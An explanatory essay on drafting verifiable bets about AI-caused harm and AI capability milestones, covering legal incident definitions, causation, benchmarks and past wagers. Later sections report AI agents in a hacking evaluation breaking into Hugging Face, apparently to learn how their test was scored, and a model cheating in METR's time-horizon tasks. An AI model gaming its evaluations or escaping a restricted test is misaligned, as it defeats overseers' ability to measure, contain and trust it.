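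A single threshold also doesn't show how bad people expect things to get. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two Metaculus questions with different thresholds. Forecasters gave an 80% chance of a disaster that passed the lower threshold and a 25% chance of one that also passed the higher. That leaves a 55% chance of a disaster in between, with 100 to 1,000 deaths or $1 billion to $200 billion in damage. Two bettors could set three or four thresholds to find out whether they disagree about disasters in general or only about enormous ones.

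A bet on the number of deaths AI causes needs a rule for which deaths to add together. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* combines deaths only if they have the same source, such as one glitch that kills people over several months. Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* adds deaths from different AI systems if they fall within 365 days. Neither rule subtracts the deaths that AI prevents. On another Manifold market, about whether people will blame AI for 1,000 deaths, a trader asked whether a fleet of self-driving cars would count if it was safer than human drivers but eventually killed a thousand people, and was told that it would. If human drivers would have killed 3,000 people on the same roads, a bet on harm would pay out even though the cars saved 2,000 lives.

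The people who supply the numbers often have interests of their own. A company might overstate its losses to an insurer and understate them to its shareholders.

A legal definition has the advantage that neither bettor wrote it. But legislators write these definitions to tell companies what to report or prevent, so the definitions leave out a lot of lawful harm. For example, a firm that replaces 10,000 clerks with software has usually broken no law. Companies can also lobby to change the definition while a bet that relies on it is still open.

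The best-known AI incident database depends on journalists, so it is less neutral than it may seem. It is a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and it detects AI incidents in the international press. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. It misses any incident that no reporter hears about. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference talk about the monitor, reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their share of all AI-related news events is stable. Somebody who bet that the count would double could therefore win because newspapers were writing more about AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also finds that attention moves between themes such as privacy, child safety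 and cyberattacks, so a fall in one kind of entry might only mean that the press was covering that theme less.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes a second database, the AI Incidents Database, in which people review each case. The database accepts near harms as well as actual ones, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone was hurt. The paper also reports a plan to open the OECD's monitor to outside submissions, which would let bettors submit the incidents they need to win.

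Ana and Ben chose an official finding, which exists only if an agency investigates and then publishes. Laws in California and New York require AI developers to report serious incidents to the state, but much of what the states learn will stay private. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law, exempts the reports from public records requests. From January 2027, California will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. New York's yearly reports begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A state official could therefore know that Ben had won without Ben finding out. The company under investigation also supplies much of the evidence, which gives it some influence over the finding.

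A panel can decide when no agency will, and it can weigh evidence that the criteria don't cover. But its verdict may depend on who sits on it, and both bettors know this when they choose the members. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* required incidents to be directly attributed to an AI system or its misuse. One commenter predicted that nothing would ever qualify, and that this would reveal more about the resolver than about the question.

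### What the official definitions cover

The OECD's definition is the broadest. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
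- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An *AI hazard* is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, so every near miss is a hazard. The definition of an incident sets no minimum size. It treats misuse as a kind of use, and financial or reputational damage to an organisation as harm to property. A bet that there would be "an AI incident" next year would almost certainly win. Perset and Aranda also define a *serious AI incident*, which requires a death or other serious harm, and an *AI disaster*, which must disrupt the functioning of a community or a society.

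The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower term. Point 49 of the European Commission's *Article 3* text defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
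- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "irreversible" would matter a lot to Ana and Ben. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples such as a power substation that would take years to replace. If hackers cut power to a million homes for 24 hours and engineers then restored it, the disruption would probably not qualify. But if one patient died because her ventilator lost power, that death alone could make the blackout a serious incident. The draft applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some medical and recruitment software, and leaves general-purpose models to a separate reporting duty.

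California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The model must also do at least one of three things:

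- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law excludes information that the public could already get in similar form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

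A catastrophic risk can exist without anyone being hurt, so a bet on whether one "occurs" would be badly worded. The law's term for an event is *critical safety incident*, which includes actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, even if no one is hurt, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

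New York's RAISE Act now has the same wording, including the threshold of more than fifty people or $1 billion, the three kinds of conduct and the exclusions, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that finalised the law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The earlier version used the term "critical harm", which Mondaq summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. A bet signed in 2025 on "critical harm under the RAISE Act" would therefore refer to a term the law no longer defines.

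California's threshold also fell before the bill passed, from more than 100 people in one California State Assembly analysis to more than 50 in a later one. The state's Department of Technology must now recommend every year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Bettors who want to use either law should copy its wording into their agreement, with the date, from the statute rather than a summary. Mondaq's comparison, for example, shortens California's test to "50+ deaths", although the law requires more than 50 people and counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

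### How much of the cause must be AI

A blackout might result from the combination of an attacker, an AI system, an unpatched server and a manager who cancelled the backup generator. If the criteria require AI to be the "sole cause", Ana can hardly lose, because somebody always built the system, connected it to something or left the weakness it exploited. Manifold's ten-million-death market sets a weaker requirement, that AI be the "main cause". The resolver then has to rank the causes, and there is no agreed way to do that when the harm would not have happened without all of them.

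Lawyers often ask whether AI was a *necessary cause*, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. The European Commission's draft guidance uses this test and also accepts a cause that was probably necessary. It includes harm that AI causes indirectly through a person's decision, such as harm to a patient whose doctor made the wrong diagnosis because an AI system misread a scan. The draft does not cover harm that results from a user's wrong and unexpected use of the system.

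A looser standard is *contributing cause*. SB 53 asks whether the model would "materially contribute", a phrase its definitions leave unexplained. The gap between the two standards can be very large. Let p₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds with AI and p₀ the chance that the same attack succeeds without it. If AI never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, then among successful AI-assisted attacks:

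share that needed AI = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Suppose attackers succeed 30% of the time with AI and 20% without it. The share of successful attacks that needed AI is then 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or one in three. AI has raised the attackers' success rate by half, yet the attack behind any particular blackout would probably have worked without it. Under a "probably necessary" test, none of these blackouts would count unless investigators knew more about the individual case, but under a "materially contribute" test they all might. AI would have to more than double the attackers' success rate for a blackout to pass the stricter test on success rates alone.

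Definitions differ on whether a harm counts when a human attacker used AI as a tool. The OECD counts it, since misuse is a kind of use. The rogue-AI market on a million deaths excludes it. Under SB 53, the answer depends on the weapon. The law covers a terrorist who gets expert-level help from a model in making a biological weapon, but probably not one who directs the same model through a cyberattack, because a human is overseeing the model.

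*The curve of AI death*, a series of Manifold markets on how many people AI disasters will kill, explains that prices on human extinction are uninformative because anyone who bets on extinction and is right will be dead. The markets' creator expected deaths from AI to follow a *power law*, in which small disasters are common and enormous ones rare, as with plagues and wars. Some people who fear AI instead expect almost no deaths until AI kills everyone. Markets on several death tolls could show which pattern traders believe in, and people would be alive to collect their winnings at all but the largest tolls.

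A trader, Jonathan Ray, then asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design a bioweapon that killed more than ten million people. The creator hadn't decided, but said that an obvious blunder by the laboratory's staff or a poor safety record would make the pandemic less of an AI disaster. The more the AI's contribution explained how infectious and deadly the disease was, the more the pandemic would count.

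These considerations can conflict. If the AI made the disease deadly and a careless technician let it out, both were necessary for the pandemic. The market's wording also requires the AI to have done something malicious, reckless or showing poor judgement, and *Probability of AI-caused disaster* adds that an AI following an authorised person's orders doesn't count. On that reading, if the AI designed the disease because its laboratory asked for it, the market would resolve no even if ten million people died and no human could have designed the disease.

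| Standard | Would the pandemic count? |
|---|---|
| AI as sole cause | No, since people ordered the design and let it escape |
| AI as necessary cause | Yes, if the laboratory could not have designed it without AI |
| AI as contributing cause | Yes, if the AI's help was substantial |
| Harm in which AI was only a tool excluded | No |
| SB 53's conduct and threshold | Probably, if a frontier model gave expert-level help that was not already public |

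The creator admitted that leaving such a large ambiguity was shameful, given how serious the risk of synthetic plagues is. A commenter on another Manifold market asked the same question about a pandemic built with AI. Two private bettors can choose their own answer. For example, they could agree that a pandemic counts if investigators find that an AI system supplied a part of the design that the laboratory could not have produced alone, no matter who released the pathogen. They would still depend on the investigators to establish this.

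### The Rees–Pinker bet

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The casualties had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. The stake was $400, for charity, and they registered the bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers.

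Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and that regulators would be no more successful at stopping them than they had been with illegal drugs. He worried about lone eccentrics as well as terrorist groups. Pinker answered that people overestimate the chance of disasters they can easily imagine.

In an April 2020 post on his blog, Bob Ostertag counted 211,533 deaths from Covid-19 and asked whether the pandemic was a bioerror or the result of more contact between people and wild animals. Reported deaths passed a million that September. The size of the disaster was by then in little doubt, so the bet depended almost entirely on where the virus came from. Rees had won if it escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker had won if it passed to people from an animal.

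Nobody could establish which. In June 2021, the New Statesman published an article by the two men, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), under a headline that asked whether it was time to decide a winner. UnHerd reported the same year that the bet had expired but was not settled. In December 2024, almost four years after the deadline, the science writer Matt Ridley wrote in The Spectator that $400 would go to charity at the end of the month, probably from Rees. Ridley, a friend of both men, thought this would probably be the wrong result. He wrote before the payment was due, so the final outcome remains unconfirmed.

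Rees had little reason to want a clear answer, even though it might have won him the bet. According to The Spectator, he thinks identifying a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China. Governments, which hold much of the evidence, may share his concern.

A finding in Rees's favour would also have supported his argument less than it might seem, because an accident at a professional laboratory would count as a bioerror without showing that millions of amateurs could cause a pandemic.

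Bets on AI harm can fail in the same way, because an attacker can hide and the company with the best records may be under suspicion itself. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of what caused the harm. But bettors can't rely on every developer, or every country, to preserve the evidence.

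The criteria therefore need a standard of proof, a final date for the evidence and a rule for settling the bet if the cause is still unknown. Suppose a panel had put the chance of a laboratory accident at 40%. Under a "more likely than not" standard, Pinker would win. If the terms instead divided the pot according to the panel's probability, $160 of the $400 would count for Rees and $240 for Pinker.

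Ben should also allow for the chance that AI causes a harm but nobody proves it. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance of an AI-caused blackout but expects investigators to identify the cause in only half of such cases. If Ana wins when the cause is unknown, Ben's chance of collecting is 15%, so he should refuse a bet with an implied probability of 20%. If the bet is instead void when the cause is unknown, his chance of winning a bet that isn't void is 15 ÷ 85, or about 18%, ignoring blackouts that had nothing to do with AI. That is still below 20%.

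### The gap in young people's employment

Investigators can examine a single blackout, but AI's effect on employment may appear only as a difference between groups of workers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. "Exposed" here describes what AI could do in an occupation, not whether any particular employer used AI to replace anyone.

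The two economists who blamed AI and interest rates for weak hiring could both accept this number. Remote work is a rival explanation. Many jobs AI can do are also jobs people can do from home, and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners they would have to train over video calls.

A hypothetical example shows how remote work alone could produce most of such a gap. Suppose remote work reduces young people's employment by 20% in every job that can be done from home, and AI has no effect. If 90% of the AI-exposed jobs and 10% of the other jobs can be done from home, employment falls by an average of 18% in the exposed jobs and 2% in the others. The 16-point gap between the two groups would look like an effect of AI.

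The two explanations can be separated by comparing jobs that are either exposed to AI or remote, but not both. If AI is responsible, the gap should also appear in exposed jobs that people do in person, and it should be small or absent in remote jobs that AI can't do. If remote work is responsible, the pattern should be the reverse. Remote work spread in 2020 and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a gap that opened only after 2022 would fit AI better, though it wouldn't rule out interest rates, which also rose in 2022.

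The economists could make at least two bets. They could bet on whether the 19% gap will exceed 25% in a later update, which would test whether it is growing but not why. Or they could bet on whether a gap of at least 10% remains among jobs that people have to do in person. This second bet comes much closer to testing whether AI or remote work caused the gap, although it won't satisfy someone who blames interest rates. Its outcome also depends on which jobs the researchers classify as exposed to AI, so the bettors need to agree on that classification before they see the results.

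They should also be careful about the population. Recent graduates and people aged 22 to 25 overlap, but many people that age have no degree, and some graduates take jobs that AI hardly affects. A finding about graduates in general could be correct without explaining the 19%.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would not mean AI had put 19% of these young people out of work. A gap can widen because the comparison group is doing well, and some of the young people may have found jobs in other occupations. Whether that harmed them depends partly on what those jobs are like. Someone who had bet on mass unemployment could not fairly claim to have won, and the paper's title itself rules out widespread displacement. Later bets on national unemployment figures also make it hard to tell whether AI is the cause, and those figures offer less detail to help settle it.

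### The Hugging Face intrusion

The cause was clearer in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded within days that its agents had probably done it. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Nobody reported any deaths.

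Two people who had bet on "a serious AI cyberattack in 2026" could easily have disagreed about whether this counted. The table lists definitions they might have borrowed for their bet, whether or not the law behind each one applied to OpenAI at the time.

| Definition | Would it count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident | Almost certainly | Any financial or reputational damage to the company is enough |
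| OECD AI hazard | Yes, if the harm was only potential | A near miss is a hazard |
| EU serious incident | Probably not | No known death, irreversible disruption or serious property damage |
| SB 53 and RAISE, harm from a catastrophic risk | No | The conduct fits, but the known damage is far below the threshold |
| SB 53 and RAISE, critical safety incident | Arguable | The clause on deceiving the developer |
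| Entry in the OECD's monitor | Very likely | The press covered it widely |
| Official finding | Depends on the wording | OpenAI and METR are not government agencies |
| Panel's verdict | Depends on the panel | What its members think "serious" means |

The European result could change if the intruders had exposed personal data, since the Act also counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The draft guidance would count only significant, large-scale interference with those rights. Its proposed threshold for property damage is more than 5% of the purchase price, which is hard to apply to a break-in that leaves the computers working.

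The American laws are harder to apply. They describe unsupervised cyberattacks, but the damage clause applies only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or losses exceed $1 billion. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Under the remaining clause, on deception, Ben could argue that agents which got out of a restricted test must have evaded OpenAI's controls. Ana could reply that evading a control isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, and that the agents were in an evaluation. But the exception for evaluations covers only those designed to produce deceptive behaviour, and this one was designed to measure hacking. They would then have to decide whether the episode demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which is close to their original disagreement.

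Clear evidence of who broke in doesn't settle how much of the blame belongs to AI, either. The creator of the "curve" markets would assign AI less blame if staff had made an obvious mistake, and somebody at OpenAI was responsible for keeping the agents isolated. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* excludes incidents in which the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. A company that tests agents for hacking ability knows that they might hack something. If that knowledge is enough to exclude an incident, a bet with this clause would leave out many of the cases that people most want to bet on, because developers tend to test for the dangers they already expect.

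## Writing a capability milestone that can be checked

The trigger of a bet can be as hard to define as the harm. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a scientist and AI sceptic, replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions, as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts. If Ana and Ben had written "AGI" into their trigger, they would now be arguing about whether their 24 months had begun.

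Most bettors replace the word with something people can look up or mark. They have used scores on a *benchmark* (a fixed set of test questions), examinations marked by a person, lists of tasks judged by a panel, and the length of the tasks an AI system can complete.

### Benchmark scores

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, thought this strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a deadline:

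- an AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge
- an AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- an AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each
- an AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a laboratory trains a single model with more than 10^30 computing operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent
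- a robot reliably washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks the cabinet at close to human speed
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

The bet offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and 3 to 1 odds in the proposers' favour for 1 January 2030. A reader called Tomás B. took the earlier deadline, with $500 staked on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the later one, staking $1,500 against the proposers' $500. These odds implied a 50% probability that at least two events would occur by the earlier deadline and a 75% probability by the later one.

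Readers objected that a person could believe the original post's 30% and still turn down a bet that needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. Barnett replied that the seven items fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give a much higher chance to two of the items being met. That may be right, but it meant the bet also tested how much time would pass between AI meeting the benchmarks and becoming dangerous, which neither side had estimated. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

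Asking for two events out of seven also made the milestone easier to meet than it looks. If each event had a 20% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least two would be 42%. If all seven depended on the same advance, so that either all happened or none did, it would be 20%. Events on an AI list usually fall between these cases, so it helps to work out both figures before agreeing on odds.

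Barnett soon became less confident of winning. In mid-2022 a Google model called Minerva scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous best had been 6.9%. He downloaded the questions and found that a large share were routine exercises, some of which an online calculator could solve. The 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already a small and old model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which made the expected value of both bets zero for him.

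Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both paid years before either deadline. Barnett conceded because he expected to lose, without waiting for proof that two items had been met. For instance, GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in each of 57 subjects, and the average doesn't show whether every subject passed.

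In his retrospective, Barnett found fault with all of his criteria except the dishwashing robot, which he still considered a good prediction. Random guessing earns 25% on MMLU, and scores were already rising fast enough to pass 90% within a few years. Training runs had been doubling in size every six months, so at that rate one would cost $1 billion within a few more years. DeepMind had shown that incorrect programs could pass all the tests in APPS. He had meant the Tesla criterion to set a human standard, but most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. In a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?*, a prediction market about the wager, he added that extending past trends would have shown that he was going to lose unless progress slowed a lot.

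About three years after the offer, one reader thought that all the benchmark and mathematics items had been met, but neither of the two "real world" ones. Barnett could have caught most of his mistakes in an afternoon. He had relied on descriptions of MATH as a difficult benchmark. Anyone choosing a benchmark for a bet should read a random sample of the questions and find out the current best score, how fast it is rising, and what a person with relevant training scores.

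### Examinations and conversations

A model may have seen a published benchmark during training. An exam written after training avoids this problem, but someone has to mark it.

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labour economics course and marked it 31 out of 100, a D. Barnett challenged him to bet that AI would keep doing badly. Under the terms in *AI Bet!*, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI may take each midterm once, and Caplan will mark its answers on the scale he uses for students. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets at least five As, counting an A-minus as an A. Barnett paid his own $500 stake in advance.

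Caplan writes and marks the exams, which gives him a lot of power over the result. Barnett can therefore appeal to Alex Tabarrok, or another economist they both accept, who may throw out an exam and replace it with the next most recent one. If more than four exams are thrown out, the bet is void and Barnett gets his money back.

GPT-4 came out two months later. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 on the same paper, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* reports a separate run, which Barnett marked at 66. Both scores were above the 60 needed for an A, but the answers and marks on individual questions differed a lot. GPT-4 answered "false" in Caplan's run and "true" in Barnett's when asked whether evidence of serious failures in the credit market would make a selfish person keener to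 stay in education. Its answers on the minimum wage earned 17 out of 20 from Caplan and 8 from Barnett. If an A had started at 70, Caplan would have recorded an A and Barnett a B, and it would have been hard to tell how much of the difference came from the marker and how much from the model.

Caplan had posted the exam and its answers on his blog, so he suspected that GPT-4 had trained on them, though friends assured him that it hadn't. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports a better check. Caplan used an exam from a new course that had no earlier exams, and GPT-4 got the highest score.

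Caplan still didn't concede the bet, because he thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That is about right for a model that gets an A nine times out of ten. If the six results are independent, it will get at least five As 89% of the time, and Caplan wins the other 11%. With a model that gets an A eight times out of ten, Barnett would lose about a third of the time. Requiring five out of six allows for only one unlucky result. The deadline is more than two years away.

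The oldest of these wagers dates from 2002, when Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil on the Long Bets site that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes were $20,000, for charity. In a Turing test, judges exchange typed messages with people and a machine and try to work out which is the machine. Under Kapor and Kurzweil's demanding rules, three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges' rankings must place it at least as high as two of the three people.

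Two hours is long enough for a judge to return to an earlier answer, or to teach the candidate something and check whether it retains it. But the full test takes 24 hours of interviews, which someone has to organise. On a literal reading of the claim, Kapor would win if nobody held the test, even if the best models could easily have passed. The bet is still open. In early 2025 the page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* listed related markets in which traders gave AI a 63% chance of passing this version of the test by the end of 2029, and gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning his bet.

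### Tasks judged by a panel

A panel can assess abilities that no benchmark covers, and it can decide that AI was able to do something nobody had tried. On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet of this kind with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

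The implied probability is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or 91%, which is very high for such a list. But each man has promised to give away his own amount whoever wins, so the result only affects where the money goes. Both men also warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

The agreement doesn't allow a separate system for each of the ten tasks, although it allows some tailoring. The judges, whom both men must accept, decide whether each task was technically feasible at modest cost. The agreement suggests that this means $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Some tasks leave much more to the judges' discretion than others.

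| Task | What the judges could check | What they would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it | Invented events, answers about the plot | Whether the AI knows when to laugh |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Answers against the text | Motives that the author only implies |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Facts against sources, length | New York Times quality |
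| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Time taken, puzzles solved | Which games make a fair sample |
| Write legal briefs | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the argument is persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Length, results of tests | How hard to look for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | How much a person helped | Almost everything |
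| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | How much a person helped | Almost everything |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Whether the finding holds up | Whether it changes its field |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form software can verify | Whether the software accepts them | Whether the formal version proves the same theorem |

Brundage wins only if AI can do eight of the ten tasks, and three of the ten refer to prizes. Even if AI did the other seven perfectly, he would still need it to produce a book, screenplay or discovery that the judges considered prize-calibre. Waiting for real prizes would not help, since a Nobel can come decades after the discovery. Judging by "calibre" avoids that wait, but the result then depends on the judges' taste.

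The parties to a bet can tighten some of a milestone's terms later. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, the parties limited it to papers that rely on results in existing formal libraries, or on results that take only a little further reading to reach. They also required 20 successes out of 20. The amendment does not yet specify the amount of further reading, which it lists as "N [TBA]".

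In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They thought AI was far more likely to manage single tasks with a later deadline, and gave a 99% chance that it would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged that by the end of 2025 AI could perhaps do the reading task but not any four of the ten. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

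Marcus is a party to the bet, so his count isn't independent, but he and Jessica Taylor could both be reading the criteria honestly. The novel task requires the AI to answer questions "reliably", but the agreement sets no number for that. A requirement of 190 correct answers out of 200, with 20 questions on each of ten novels published after the model's training, would probably have settled the matter by now. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Brundage accepted the list for the bet, but the objection matters to someone copying it as a definition of AGI.

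Bettors can also make a matter of taste checkable by naming a judge. Taylor records a $1,000 bet between Michael Druggan and another user of X that depends on what Litt says on 31 December 2030 about whether AI has produced any interesting mathematics research. But Litt isn't a disinterested judge, because he has his own bet with Besiroglu that AI won't be able to write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal.

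### The length of a task

METR's *time horizon* combines results from many tasks into one number. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and finds the task length at which the system would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means the system has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

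A single number that rises over time is attractive for a bet. Traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave 96% to the option "The METR time horizon will exceed 20 hours". Then, in June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differed in how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated, since counting those attempts as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. The option had come true on the two higher estimates but not on the lowest, and its wording doesn't specify how cheating should be scored.

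METR did not regard the three figures as robust, and it had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The test therefore could not reliably measure a threshold of 20 hours. Bettors who use a time horizon should choose a value well within the range of the tasks, or they will probably end up disputing the result.

### What the failures add to the wording

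Suppose Ana and Ben decide that "a supervised test" is too vague for their trigger. They instead choose the milestone that an AI system breaks into at least 30 of the 40 simulated utility networks kept by an independent laboratory. That wording doesn't settle any of the following cases.

Benchmarks change after people have bet on them. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43, so reaching 80% took 40 correct answers on the old version and takes 35 on the new one. Tying a bet to the old version is a poor fix, because a system gets no credit for a correct answer when the official one is wrong. Ana and Ben could accept corrections to existing networks, ignore networks the laboratory adds later, and set the threshold at 75% of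 the original networks that remain. They also need a minimum number of remaining networks, because 75% would mean very little if only four were left.

Faulty scoring can trigger a milestone too early or too late. APPS accepted some wrong programs, which would trigger it too early. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, rejected some correct ones. OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that models often failed and found in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, so a milestone of 95% might have been reached only by a model that had memorised the expected answers. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

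The test set-up can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an AI copes with unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Both results are genuine, but a bet on "80% on ARC-AGI-3" would be won with the second harness and still undecided with the standard one. For a bet on harm, the more generous set-up is usually the better choice, because an attacker will use whatever software works best. Ana and Ben should also say what tools the AI gets, and whether "unaided" allows a person to restart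 it when it crashes.

Ana and Ben also need to limit the number of attempts. Their original trigger was the first time a system breaks in. If a system has only a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, so the date of the first success depends largely on how often people try. Repeated runs of the same model can differ a lot even on ordinary questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, a report on a May 2026 mathematics workshop, found drastic variation from run to run. Ana and Ben could give the system five attempts at each network and count the network only if it succeeds in at least three.

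A cost limit stops a very rich company from reaching the milestone years before anyone else could afford to. Besiroglu and Litt allow $100,000 of computing per paper, while Marcus and Brundage's agreement allows $1 million per task. Spending more doesn't always buy a better result: Astra's 99.9% result cost ARC Prize $19,000, and its 62.7% result cost $26,000. The limit should depend on the harm. If Ben is worried about criminal gangs, he and Ana should allow what a gang could spend on one target. If he is worried about governments, they can leave the limit out.

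The clause on cheating is the most awkward one to write in a bet about dangerous abilities. Barnett and Besiroglu excluded results in which a system broke the benchmark's rules or had trained on the test questions. That makes sense for mathematics, where a stolen answer shows no mathematical ability. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to find out how their hacking test was scored. A rule that excluded cheating would discard their test result, even though breaking into a real company is better evidence of hacking ability than any score on the test. Ana and Ben could exclude any run in which the AI obtained the answers or altered the score, but let their adjudicator decide whether the cheating itself demonstrated the milestone.

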